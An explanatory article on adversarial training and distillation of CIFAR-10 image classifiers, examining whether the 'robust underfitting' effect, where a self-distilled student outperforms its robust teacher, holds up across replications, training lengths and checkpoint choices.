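# Robust underfitting in adversarial training: why a second round of training, with the first model as teacher, can add robustness

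## Adversarial training, distillation and how robustness is measured

Robust underfitting is a name for an odd result in machine learning. After a neural network is trained to resist deliberately misleading images, a fresh copy trained on its predictions sometimes resists them better than the original. This procedure combines adversarial training, which exposes a network to inputs altered to fool it while it learns, with knowledge distillation, which trains one network on the outputs of another. Adversarial training is widely used, and the survey *Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists uses from malware detection to language models. But almost everything known about robust underfitting comes from image classifiers, and most of it from one small dataset.

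That dataset is CIFAR-10, which contains 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. Of these, 50,000 are for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so a network receives 3,072 numbers. CIFAR-100 has the same format but 100 classes, which makes it much harder to classify.

Four networks recur in the experiments, and their sizes matter to the argument. MobileNetV2, a design meant for phones, has about 2.3 million parameters (adjustable weights), ResNet-18 has 11.2 million and WideResNet-34-10 has 46.2 million, according to *Adversarially Robust Distillation* (Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues, 2019). WideResNet-70-16 has about 267 million. In the WideResNet names, the first number is the depth in layers and the second is the width as a multiple of a thin baseline.

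### Adversarial examples

A classifier *g* returns one score per class, and its answer is the class with the highest score. Take an image *x* that it correctly puts in class *c*. Following Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, an adversarial example is any valid image *z* for which

$$\arg\max_k g_k(z) \neq c \quad \text{and} \quad d(x,z) \leq \epsilon.$$

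Here *d* measures distance and ε is the limit on the attacker. On CIFAR-10 the usual distance is the largest change to any single value (the ℓ∞ norm), and the usual limit is 8/255. The attacker may therefore change all 3,072 values in an image at once, each by at most 8 steps up or down on the 0-to-255 brightness scale. People barely notice such a change, but it defeats ordinary networks. Goldblum and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 in the normal way to 94.75% accuracy on clean test images, and a standard attack reduced its accuracy to 0.0%.

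The attack was projected gradient descent, or PGD. It assumes an attacker who has the network's weights and can therefore compute, for every pixel value, whether a small increase would raise or lower the network's loss (its error, as a differentiable number). Each step moves every value by a fixed amount α in the harmful direction, then pulls back whatever has strayed past the limit:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big).$$

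θ stands for the weights, *y* for the correct label, and Π for the pulling back. Suppose a pixel value starts at 100 on the brightness scale, the attack begins from a random nearby point, 103, and the harmful direction is up. Steps of 2 take the value to 105, to 107 and to 109, which the projection cuts to 108. There it stays unless the gradient changes sign.

### Training against the attack

The standard recipe for a defence comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They wrote the goal as a min-max problem:

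$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big].$$

The attacker solves the inner maximum by finding the change δ, within the limit, that raises the loss the most. The trainer solves the outer minimum by choosing weights that keep this worst-case loss as low as possible, on average over images.

In each step of adversarial training, the program draws a batch of perhaps 128 training images and gives each a random change within the limit. It then runs PGD on each image with the weights frozen, commonly for ten steps of 2/255. It discards the clean images, computes the loss on the attacked ones against their correct labels, and adjusts the weights slightly to lower that loss. Because the attack always targets the current weights, the same image yields a different adversarial example each time it is used.

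It isn't obvious that this procedure lowers the min-max objective, because the weight update treats the attacked image as fixed, even though changing the weights would also change the attack. By Danskin's theorem, this shortcut is sound if the attacker finds the exact maximum and the loss is smooth. Neither condition holds for real networks, but Mądry and colleagues still saw the adversarial loss fall steadily when they used the procedure.

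Their wide ResNet reached 87.3% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 test images and 45.8% under 20-step PGD. The same architecture with ordinary training reached 95.2% on clean images, so adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by about eight points. It also takes more computing time. Goldblum and colleagues needed 41 hours on one graphics card to train a MobileNetV2 adversarially, against 5 hours for distillation on clean images over the same number of passes through the data.

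Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, turned that price into a dial. They split a network's error under attack into two parts: images it gets wrong even when clean, and images it gets right but which lie so close to the boundary between classes that a permitted change pushes them across. Their method, TRADES, gives each part its own term. In the notation of later papers (the original writes the weight as 1/λ), the loss is

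$$\mathrm{CE}(f(x), y) + \lambda \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \leq \epsilon} \mathrm{KL}(f(x'), f(x)).$$

CE is cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, which is small when the network assigns the correct class a high probability. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero when they are identical.

TRADES uses the correct label *y* only for the clean image. For the attacked image *x′*, the target is the network's own prediction on the clean version, and the attacker tries to increase the difference between the two predictions instead of pushing the network towards a wrong answer. If the network gives a blurry photograph of a cat 60% cat and 40% dog, the target for the attacked copy is the same 60/40 split in the second term of TRADES, but 100% cat in standard adversarial training.

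The weight λ controls the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness. On a ResNet-18, Zhang and colleagues measured 87.01% clean accuracy and 44.68% accuracy under 20-step PGD at λ = 1. At λ = 5, clean accuracy fell to 81.72% and accuracy under PGD rose to 50.64%. A WideResNet-34-10 at λ = 6 reached 84.92% clean accuracy and 56.61% under PGD, and that network was later the teacher in several distillation experiments.

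### Distillation and temperature

Zi, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation*, describe TRADES as a network acting as its own teacher. The idea of a teacher is older and did not originally concern attacks. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, used it to compress large networks into small ones. A hard label gives one class a probability of one and all others zero. A trained network's output is a soft label, which spreads probability over the classes, and the way it is spread carries information. In Hinton and colleagues' example, a good network gives an image of a BMW a very small probability of being a garbage truck, and a far smaller one of being a carrot.

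Confident networks push those small probabilities so near zero that they hardly affect training. The remedy is a temperature τ, which divides the raw scores *z* before they become probabilities:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/\tau)}.$$

Suppose a teacher looks at a picture of a cat and gives scores of 6 for cat, 3 for dog and 0 for truck.

| Label | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
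| Hard label | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Soft label, τ = 1 | 95.0% | 4.7% | 0.2% |
| Soft label, τ = 3 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| Soft label, τ = 30 | 36.7% | 33.2% | 30.1% |

The order of the classes never changes. At τ = 3 the likeness between cats and dogs has become a sizeable part of the target. The student *S* then learns from the teacher *T* by minimising

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(S(x), y) + \alpha\,\tau^2\,\mathrm{KL}(S^{\tau}(x), T^{\tau}(x)),$$

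where the superscript means that both networks use the same temperature and α divides the weight between soft and hard labels. After training, the student runs at temperature 1.

The factor τ² keeps the soft term from becoming negligible at high temperatures. The term's gradient on each of the student's scores is the difference between the student's and the teacher's probabilities, divided by τ. That difference itself shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/τ as both distributions flatten, so without the factor the gradient would shrink roughly in proportion to 1/τ². With the factor, the last row of the table is more useful than it looks. Hinton and colleagues show that at very high temperatures the loss amounts to matching the teacher's raw scores, once each set of scores has been shifted to average zero.

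On handwritten digits, a large network made 67 test errors and a smaller network trained alone made 146. The smaller network made only 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's soft labels at temperature 20.

### Adversarial distillation

Goldblum and colleagues asked whether robustness passes from teacher to student in the same way. It did not pass from an ordinary teacher, whose students scored 0.0% under 20-step PGD. A MobileNetV2 student scored 38.21% when its teacher was an adversarially trained ResNet-18, which itself scored 44.46%, although the student trained only on clean images. But distilling from a much more robust teacher, the TRADES WideResNet-34-10, gave a student score of only 21.69%.

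Their method, Adversarially Robust Distillation (ARD), puts the attack back into the student's training:

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(S^{\tau}(x), y) + \alpha\,\tau^2\,\mathrm{KL}(S^{\tau}(x'), T^{\tau}(x)).$$

The student receives the attacked image *x′*, and its target is the teacher's output on the clean image *x*. PGD builds *x′* against the student, using the hard label. On CIFAR-10, Goldblum and colleagues set τ = 30 and α = 1. Setting α = 1 removes the hard label from the loss, so it is used only to build *x′*. The teacher never processes an attacked image, so its soft labels can be computed and stored before the student trains.

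With ARD, a MobileNetV2 student of the TRADES teacher reached 50.42% robust accuracy on test images under 20-step PGD, compared with 46.90% for the same network after standard adversarial training. The ResNet-18 teacher was twelve points less robust than the TRADES teacher, but its student scored only 0.2 points lower, at 50.22%. That student was much more robust than its own teacher, and students also surpassed their teachers when the two shared an architecture.

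The gain depends on soft labels from an adversarially trained teacher, which Zi and colleagues call robust soft labels. When the ResNet-18 teacher had only ordinary training, ARD still produced a fairly robust MobileNetV2, at 44.61%, but adversarial training with hard labels and no teacher did better.

### Underfitting, overfitting and robust overfitting

A model underfits when its error stays high even on the images it trained on. Either it lacks the capacity to come close to the right function with any setting of its weights, or training stopped before finding a setting that does. A model overfits when its training error keeps falling while its error on test images rises, because it is learning patterns that are specific to the training set. Both definitions apply to adversarial training if the errors are measured under attack.

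Mądry and colleagues found an extreme case of underfitting in small networks trained against PGD. The networks gave the same answer for every image, although they could learn an accurate classifier from clean images. Separating the neighbourhoods around images takes a more complicated boundary than separating the images themselves, and these networks lacked the capacity to represent one.

Overfitting was more of a surprise, because long training rarely hurts test accuracy in ordinary deep learning. People therefore trained robust networks to the end of the schedule too. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) trained a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs (passes through the training set), cutting the learning rate tenfold at epochs 100 and 150. Accuracy on test images under 10-step PGD peaked at 56.8% soon after the first cut. By the end of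 training it had fallen to 48.6%, even though the loss on attacked training images kept falling. Accuracy on clean test images rose slightly over the same period, from 86.1% to 86.6%, so anyone watching only clean accuracy would have missed the problem.

Rice and colleagues called this robust overfitting and found it on every dataset they tried. On CIFAR-100, the error under attack rose from 71.9% to 78.6%. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, it rose from 62.7% to 85.5% under a limit of 4/255, though the final figure is noisy. Gentler learning-rate schedules, penalties on large weights and two kinds of image augmentation did not improve much on stopping early. Adding a large set of unlabelled images and stopping early did help. Wider networks reached better peaks but still declined afterwards. The one exception was a ResNet-18 trained with TRADES on its short default schedule,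 which showed no decline. They attributed this to the combination of the early finish and the small network's limited capacity.

Papers have since tended to report two numbers, one for the best checkpoint (the saved network at its peak robust accuracy) and one for the last. Choosing the best checkpoint on test images is a mild form of cheating, but it seems to inflate the result only slightly. When Rice and colleagues used 1,000 held-out training images instead, the chosen ResNet-18 checkpoint had 46.9% error under attack, compared with 46.7% for the one chosen on test images.

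Whether a new method looks like progress can depend on which checkpoint a paper uses as its baseline. With early stopping, plain adversarial training reached 42.3% error under the 20-step PGD attack that Zhang and colleagues had used, slightly lower than the 43.4% they had reported for TRADES. Much of the apparent improvement from new algorithms since 2017 had come from when training stopped.

### AutoAttack

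Every robust accuracy figure is an upper bound, since a better attack might make the model misclassify more images. PGD, for example, can fail because of rounding. If a network gives the correct class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy rounds to zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein demonstrated this on a published CIFAR-10 defence. Dividing all the network's scores by a constant did not change its predictions, but it restored the gradients, and PGD then succeeded far more often.

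Their replacement, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings:

- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, with the cross-entropy loss;
- the same attack aimed at nine wrong classes in turn, with a loss that ignores the scale of the scores;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that crosses a class boundary;
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and simply queries the network up to 5,000 times.

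AutoAttack counts an image as robustly classified only if all four of its attacks fail. On more than 50 published classifiers, it nearly always gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported, and for 13 of them the difference exceeded ten percentage points.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up the public leaderboard that made AutoAttack the standard test. It also invites attacks tailored to a particular defence, for cases where AutoAttack may overestimate robustness. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the 98 CIFAR-10 models on the *RobustBench* leaderboard at the 8/255 limit average 53.44% accuracy under AutoAttack. The best model, a WideResNet-94-16 that is deeper than any of the four networks above, reaches 75.28% under AutoAttack and 93.6% on clean images.

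Zi and colleagues measured the small networks' robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images under both kinds of attack and at both checkpoints, as shown below. The PGD attack uses the settings of Zhang and colleagues. The ARD teacher is the TRADES WideResNet-34-10, which has a robust accuracy of 53.08% under AutoAttack.

| Student and training | PGD, best | PGD, last | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, last |
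|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, standard adversarial | 51.11% | 48.72% | 45.83% | 43.64% |
| ResNet-18, TRADES | 53.68% | 53.66% | 49.23% | 49.27% |
| ResNet-18, ARD | 54.20% | 53.74% | 49.19% | 48.90% |
| MobileNetV2, standard adversarial | 51.74% | 51.48% | 46.32% | 45.92% |
| MobileNetV2, TRADES | 52.36% | 52.36% | 47.17% | 47.17% |
| MobileNetV2, ARD | 52.87% | 52.44% | 48.34% | 48.01% |

Changing both the attack and the checkpoint lowers robust accuracy in the table's first row from 51.11% to 43.64%, a larger difference than between any two methods on the same measure. On ResNet-18, ARD beats TRADES by half a point under PGD at the best checkpoint but has no lead under AutoAttack. On MobileNetV2, ARD keeps a lead of a little over one point. Robust overfitting also varies by method and model. Between the best and last checkpoints, standard adversarial training loses 2.2 points under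 AutoAttack on ResNet-18 but only 0.4 on the smaller MobileNetV2, while TRADES loses nothing on either.

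## What happens when a robust model is trained a second time

ARD still uses the hard label to build its attacked images, which Zi and colleagues thought could be improved. They compared the losses of the main methods and noticed that robustness tended to rise with the use of robust soft labels, from standard adversarial training to TRADES to ARD. Their method, Robust Soft Label Adversarial Distillation (RSLAD), uses the teacher's predictions in every term and no hard labels.

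### How RSLAD works

The teacher's weights stay fixed throughout. At each training step, the program passes a batch of clean images through the teacher and keeps the predictions *T(x)*, at temperature 1. It then builds an attacked version of each image against the student. PGD takes its usual ten steps, starting almost exactly at the clean image, but each step is now meant to widen the gap between the student's prediction and the teacher's:

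$$x' = \arg\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty \leq \epsilon} \mathrm{KL}(S(z), T(x)).$$

The student processes both the clean and the attacked image, and the program adjusts its weights to lower

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}(S(x), T(x)) + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(S(x'), T(x)).$$

Suppose the teacher classifies a clean photograph as 70% cat and 30% dog. The attacker looks for the permitted change that moves the student's answer furthest from 70/30, and the student learns to answer 70/30 with or without the change. An attack based on the hard label would only try to lower the probability of cat, but this attack can also raise the loss by pushing the student to 99% cat. If the teacher is wrong about an image, neither formula corrects the mistake.

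Dividing the second formula by 1 − α gives a loss very close to that of TRADES. The teacher's prediction *T(x)* replaces the hard label as the target for the clean image, and the network's own prediction as the target for the attacked one. The ratio α/(1 − α) corresponds to λ. Zi and colleagues got their best result at a ratio of 5, near the usual TRADES setting of 6, although robust accuracy hardly changed at any ratio above 1. So when the teacher is a TRADES network of the student's size, a round of RSLAD is roughly a second run of TRADES with fixed targets from an already trained network, which makes TRADES the natural baseline.

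With the WideResNet-34-10 teacher, RSLAD brought ResNet-18 to 51.49% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 test images and MobileNetV2 to 50.17%, both about two points above ARD. To find the source of the gain, Zi and colleagues changed ARD's attack and training loss separately and then together on ResNet-18, training for 300 epochs in every run. ARD alone reached 49.70%, changing only the attack gave 50.35%, and changing only the loss gave 49.94%. Changing both gave the full 51.49%, a gain twice the sum of the separate gains. When they used the teacher's predictions on the attacked images as the targets in every term, robust accuracy fell to 49.79%, mostly because of using those targets in the attack.

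### Six teachers for one student

To test whether larger teachers make a small network more robust, Zi and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 student on CIFAR-10 with RSLAD six times, each time with a different teacher. Four of the teachers were trained with TRADES: ResNet-18, the deeper ResNet-34 and ResNet-50, and WideResNet-34-10. The other two, which were the largest, came from a 2020 study by Gowal and colleagues on the limits of adversarial training. The table gives each student's robust accuracy on test images under AutoAttack, measured at its best checkpoint.

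| Teacher | Teacher, AutoAttack | Student, AutoAttack | Student minus teacher | Student, clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 49.23% | 50.75% | +1.52 | 81.14% |
| ResNet-34 | 50.46% | 50.64% | +0.18 | 81.96% |
| ResNet-50 | 50.47% | 50.80% | +0.33 | 82.19% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 53.08% | 51.49% | −1.59 | 83.38% |
| WideResNet-34-20 | 56.86% | 50.49% | −6.37 | 83.36% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 57.20% | 50.27% | −6.93 | 82.96% |

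The student was more robust than its teacher in three cases, and by the widest margin when the two shared an architecture. In 2019, Goldblum and colleagues had already seen students become more robust than teachers with the same architecture. Zi and colleagues called this effect the robust underfitting of adversarial training, "where robustness can be improved by training the model the second time" with the first model as teacher. They used another term, robust saturation, to describe how the student's robustness rises and then falls as the teacher gets larger and more robust. They suggested that an overly complex teacher is too hard for the student to learn from.

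Calling this underfitting is an interpretation, because underfitting would show in accuracy on the training images, and Zi and colleagues reported accuracy only on test images.

In the table, three of the six students are more robust than their teachers, but all six benefit from having a teacher. Even the least robust student, at 50.27%, is about a percentage point above the 49.23% that ResNet-18 reached with TRADES and no teacher. Zi and colleagues described the range in which students surpass their teachers as the one where distillation can boost robustness. That range is too narrow, because the most robust student did not surpass its teacher.

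As the teachers get larger, the student stops overtaking them mainly because they get better, and only slightly because the student gets worse. Robust accuracy varies by eight points among the teachers but by only 1.2 among the students. The student would not have overtaken any teacher with robust accuracy much above 51%, whatever the teacher's size.

Robust saturation rests on small differences too. Apart from the student of WideResNet-34-10, the students all score within 0.53 points of one another, with no clear trend. Replacing the WideResNet-34-10 teacher with WideResNet-34-20 lowers the student's accuracy by a full point under AutoAttack but only 0.09 points under PGD (55.94% to 55.85%). The source of the teachers also changes between these two models, so they differ in more than size. Zi and colleagues had also tuned α with WideResNet-34-10 as the teacher, though this probably mattered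 little, since the results varied little with α. They tested one teacher trained by a different method, with a robust accuracy of about 54%, and its student reached 51.62%, almost the same as with the TRADES teacher.

Later work has not found a simple relation between a teacher's size and its student's robustness. In *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2025) used RSLAD to train ResNet-18 students from a range of published robust models. A WideResNet-28-10 teacher with 63.38% robust accuracy under AutoAttack produced a student with 41.08%, while a far larger WideResNet-70-16 teacher with 64.20% produced a student with 50.94%. The weaker student is well below a ResNet-18 trained with TRADES alone, so the finding that all six teachers helped does not extend to robust teachers in general. Lee and Chung trace the difference to how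 confident the teacher is on images that the student has attacked successfully or unsuccessfully, rather than to the teacher's size.

### What else changed between the two rounds

The claim behind the name "robust underfitting" depends on the first row of the table, where a ResNet-18 trained with a ResNet-18 teacher gains 1.52 points. But the second round differed from the first in several ways besides the teacher.

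The most obvious is training time. The student trained for 300 epochs and the teacher for 100. Zi and colleagues ran TRADES for 300 epochs as well, which allows a closer comparison:

| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 test images | Clean, best | PGD, best | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, 100 epochs | 81.93% | 53.68% | 49.23% | 49.27% |
| TRADES, 300 epochs | 82.06% | 53.96% | 49.50% | 47.59% |
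| RSLAD with ResNet-18 teacher, 300 epochs | 81.14% | 55.31% | 50.75% | 50.65% |

Longer training accounts for about 0.27 points of the original gain, leaving 1.25. At the last checkpoint, the student's lead is much larger, at 3.06 points, because 300 epochs of TRADES caused the robust overfitting that 100 epochs had avoided, while the student lost almost no robustness. The two rounds together took 400 epochs, so the fairest baseline would be 400 epochs of TRADES, but another 100 epochs seem unlikely to help a network that was already getting worse.

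Clean accuracy is a more awkward problem. The student scores 0.92 points lower on clean images than the network trained with TRADES for 300 epochs, and TRADES can itself trade clean accuracy for robustness through its parameter λ. In Zhang and colleagues' ResNet-18 results, raising λ from 1 to 5 added about 1.1 points of accuracy under PGD for each point of clean accuracy lost. At that rate, a higher λ could have added about one point under PGD without a teacher, and the student's whole lead under PGD is 1.35 points. The rate probably gets worse at higher values of λ, so this estimate is likely too high. But Zi and colleagues did not run TRADES at a higher λ, so the six-teacher experiment alone can't rule out that much of the gain comes from trading away clean accuracy.

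The loss also changed, and some of that change is unavoidable because a student can use a teacher's predictions only if the loss includes them. But the new loss is not sufficient by itself, because the same RSLAD formulas gave much less robust students when the soft labels came from a source other than a robust network.

Some of the gains could be due to chance, because Zi and colleagues reported one figure per setting, with no repeated runs or error bars. Maroto, Ortiz-Jiménez and Frossard (2022) repeated a similar ResNet-18 experiment four times in *On the benefits of knowledge distillation for adversarial robustness*, which gives a rough idea of the noise. Their robust accuracy under AutoAttack had a standard deviation of 0.17 points. If the same spread applied to Zi and colleagues' networks, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 0.24 points. The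 student's gain of 1.25 points over a teacher with the same architecture is five times that and is very unlikely to be luck. Its leads of 0.18 and 0.33 points over its ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 teachers could easily be luck, so the same-architecture case is the only one of the three in which the student clearly overtook its teacher.

The choice of checkpoint seems to matter less. Zi and colleagues picked each best checkpoint by its accuracy under PGD, apparently on test images, and then measured it with AutoAttack. This inflated the scores of both teacher and student, but Rice and colleagues had found such inflation to be small. At the last checkpoint, which requires no selection, the student still leads the 100-epoch TRADES network by 1.38 points.

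A gain of about one point on one architecture and one dataset, even if real, would be only modest evidence for robust underfitting, especially since some of the gain may come from giving up clean accuracy. The evidence is stronger now because other groups have repeated the experiment.

### Later tests with a teacher of the student's own architecture

Training a network on the predictions of an earlier copy is also called self-distillation. Maroto and colleagues studied it with their own method, Adversarial Knowledge Distillation, which trains the student on attacked images. The target for each image mixes the hard label with the teacher's prediction on the same attacked image. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 46.99% without a teacher to 47.66% with one. RSLAD, with some of the hard label mixed back in, reached 47.31%. Teacher and student each had a budget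 of 50 epochs, so the student had no advantage in training time, though their learning-rate schedules differed. Both gains are smaller than the one Zi and colleagues found, and clean accuracy fell by about 1.5 percentage points.

The gain was much larger on CIFAR-100, from 19.67% to 24.61%. Part of it probably comes from a weak starting point, since Zi and colleagues got 21.79% from a ResNet-18 with standard adversarial training at its best checkpoint. The student is still almost three points above that figure.

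Maroto and colleagues also tested a larger network, a WideResNet-28, on CIFAR-10. They trained it with the strongest recipe then available, which included extra images from a generative model and averaging of the weights over training, and it reached 58.18% accuracy under AutoAttack. A second WideResNet-28, trained with the same additions and with the first as teacher, reached 61.23%. Clean accuracy also rose, from 87.78% to 88.40%, so the second network did not gain robustness simply by giving up clean accuracy. The result also shows that the effect is not limited to small or poorly trained networks.

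In *Robust Distillation via Untargeted and Targeted Intermediate Adversarial Samples*, Dong, Koniusz and colleagues (2024) ran the widest set of same-architecture tests, covering seven distillation methods, two small networks and two datasets. They trained all the teachers with TRADES at a weight of 6. The figures below give robust accuracy on test images under AutoAttack for four of the methods. IAD is a variant of ARD that relies less on the teacher when the teacher does badly on the attacked image. DARWIN, their own method, also trains on the intermediate images that PGD produces before the final one, and on images altered to make the model predict a particular wrong class.

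| | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | MobileNetV2, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher (TRADES) | 48.90% | 47.15% | 23.78% | 22.36% |
| Student, ARD | 49.19% | 48.85% | 26.13% | 26.05% |
| Student, IAD | 48.90% | 49.14% | 26.66% | 26.11% |
| Student, RSLAD | 50.78% | 49.74% | 26.46% | 25.47% |
| Student, DARWIN | 51.31% | 50.97% | 26.89% | 26.33% |

The RSLAD result for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 closely replicates the 2021 experiment. Zi and colleagues' student reached 50.75%, and this one reached 50.78% with a slightly weaker teacher. Across all seven methods and four combinations of network and dataset, the student beat its teacher in 26 of 28 comparisons. Both exceptions involve ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where IAD gained nothing and another method, CRDND, lost half a point. The original claim was made in this setting, where the effect is weakest and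 depends most on the method. The students gained at least 1.7 points with MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-10 and at least 2.3 with either network on CIFAR-100.

The effect on clean accuracy was again mixed. RSLAD lowered it in all four columns, by between 0.6 and 1.2 points, while ARD raised it in three. On CIFAR-100, the ARD student with a ResNet-18 teacher gained 1.59 points on clean images and 2.35 under AutoAttack. The loss of clean accuracy in the 2021 experiment therefore seems to come from using RSLAD with a small teacher, rather than being an unavoidable result of second-round training.

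Dong and colleagues also trained the same students with a larger teacher, a WideResNet-34. On CIFAR-10, it made a ResNet-18 student slightly more robust with every method, for example by 0.41 points with RSLAD and 0.93 with DARWIN. On CIFAR-100, the smaller teacher was often better. A ResNet-18 student trained with ARD reached 26.13% with a teacher of its own architecture and 25.30% with the WideResNet, although the WideResNet was 3.6 points more robust than the small teacher. The same happened with IAD, and with both methods when the student was a MobileNetV2. RSLAD and DARWIN did slightly better with the large teacher for both students. Differences this small from single runs call for some caution, but students clearly lost very little robustness here by learning from a small teacher.

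The same paper reports larger numbers for self-distilled ResNet-18 students trained with a million extra images from a generative model. They reached between 52.60% and 56.41% on CIFAR-10, up to 7.5 points above their teacher. The teacher had trained without those images, so the comparison does not separate the effect of a second round from the effect of more data. In Maroto and colleagues' WideResNet experiment, the teacher and student both had the extra images.

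### Which checkpoint becomes the teacher

"The model trained the first time" is ambiguous, because a training run passes through many models. In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) varied only which of these models served as the teacher. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs with standard adversarial training, which causes marked robust overfitting. From that run they saved the best checkpoint, typically from between epochs 100 and 120, and the last checkpoint. They then used ARD to train new ResNet-18 students from each teacher.

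The best and last checkpoints shared an architecture, a training set, a loss and roughly the first hundred epochs of training. The student's robust overfitting was milder with the best checkpoint as teacher but worse with the last, with accuracy on attacked test images dropping further in the later epochs. Repeating the training is therefore not enough by itself to make a second round useful.

Lee and Chung show this result as curves and give no table of final accuracies, so it establishes the direction of the effect better than its size. It also concerns the decline after the peak, whereas Zi and colleagues' gain of 1.25 points is a difference between peaks. Maroto and colleagues give some evidence on the final level of robustness. They stopped training their ResNet-18 teacher at different epochs and found that a teacher from the middle of training produced the most robust student, both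 with RSLAD and with their own method. Their best setting used a teacher from epoch 30 of 50. Stopping early did not help with the WideResNet-28, where the student reached 59.97% with a teacher stopped at epoch 100 and 60.55% with a fully trained teacher. They attribute this to the recipe's data augmentation, which delays when a network starts to memorise its training images.

By this standard, the original experiment had a favourable teacher. Zi and colleagues' ResNet-18 teacher has the same scores as the best checkpoint of their 100-epoch TRADES run, which had lost no robust accuracy under AutoAttack by its end. If they had used the last checkpoint of the 300-epoch run, which had lost almost two points, the second round might have given quite different results.

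## The view that the first training leaves the model underfit

Both rounds of training use the same architecture and the same 50,000 images, but the second produces a student about a point more robust than its teacher. Because the architecture is the same, the student's weights were also possible for the teacher, but the first round stopped at a worse setting. This is the argument for the name "robust underfitting".

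One ResNet-18 reaches 50.75% accuracy under AutoAttack, so a lack of capacity can't be what held the first one at 49.50%. This narrow point is hard to dispute, and it holds regardless of how the better weights were found.

### Two senses of underfitting

The argument leaves open why the first round missed those weights. Let *L*(θ) be the average loss on attacked training images, which training tries to lower, and *R*(θ) the error on attacked test images, which papers report. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the weights after the first and second rounds, the experiments show that

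$$R(\theta_2) < R(\theta_1).$$

Textbook underfitting would mean that the first round left the training loss *L* higher than it needed to be. A gain in robustness on test images doesn't show whether this happened. Suppose the first network withstands attacks on 60% of training images and 49% of test images, and the second withstands them on 50% of test images. If the second network's training figure is 65%, it has fitted the training set better, and the first was underfit in the textbook sense. If the figure is 55%, the second network has fitted the training set worse, and its gain came from overfitting less.

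In the remaining, weaker sense of the word, a network is underfit if training failed to find a better setting of its weights. The second round shows that the first model was underfit in this sense, but so does any improvement in training that keeps the same architecture. This includes early stopping, which works by fitting the training images less.

The best checkpoint of a first round is usually underfit by the textbook definition. Its training loss is high because it is saved while the loss is still falling. But the obvious fix, training for longer, leads to robust overfitting. Anyone who defends the textbook reading therefore has to believe that there is another route to a low training loss, one that hard-label training misses and along which test robustness also rises.

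### How hard attacked images are to fit

That belief is plausible, because attacked images are much harder to fit than clean ones. Mądry and colleagues started with a tiny network for handwritten digits, with two filters in its first layer and four in its second, and kept doubling its size. Small networks collapsed to a single answer under PGD training. As capacity grew, the loss on attacked training images fell, which is a standard sign that the smaller networks were underfit.

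Mądry and colleagues attributed the collapse to limited capacity, but a failed training run doesn't prove that no good setting of the weights exists. Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020), in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, argue that small models often have robust settings that adversarial training fails to find. Their example is pruning, which deletes most of the weights of a large robust network and can leave a small robust one. But a pruned network keeps the layout of the large one, so the example doesn't show that an ordinary ResNet-18 has such settings.

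Their account of why training misses them is more persuasive. It concerns the loss landscape, meaning the loss as a function of the weights, and they illustrate it with a model that has one weight θ and one input, *x* = 1. The loss is log(1 + e^(θ*x*)), so training should push θ down. An attacker who can move *x* by ε will choose *x* + ε when θ is positive and *x* − ε when θ is negative. This switch puts a kink in the loss at θ = 0, where the slope jumps from (1 − ε)/2 to (1 + ε)/2. For ε = 0.6 the slope goes from 0.2 to 0.8. Both values are positive, so training can still push θ below zero. For ε = 1.2 the slope goes from −0.1 to 1.1, so the loss is lowest at θ = 0, where the model gives the same answer for every input.

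For larger models, Liu and colleagues prove a bound on how much the gradient can differ between two settings of the weights:

$$\|\nabla L_\epsilon(\theta) - \nabla L_\epsilon(\theta')\| \leq L_{\theta\theta}\,\|\theta - \theta'\| + 2\epsilon L_{\theta x}.$$

The constants L_θθ and L_θx limit how fast the gradient changes with the weights and with the input. In ordinary training ε is zero, so nearby weight settings have nearly the same gradient. In adversarial training the last term stays even when the two settings are very close, because a tiny change in the weights can switch the attack to a quite different image.

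Their measurements on ResNet-18 are consistent with this explanation. With a larger attack limit, the gradients were smaller at the start of training, and the weights took longer to leave their starting region. When training stopped, the gradients were still large and the weights had not settled, whereas in ordinary training the gradients had almost vanished by the end.

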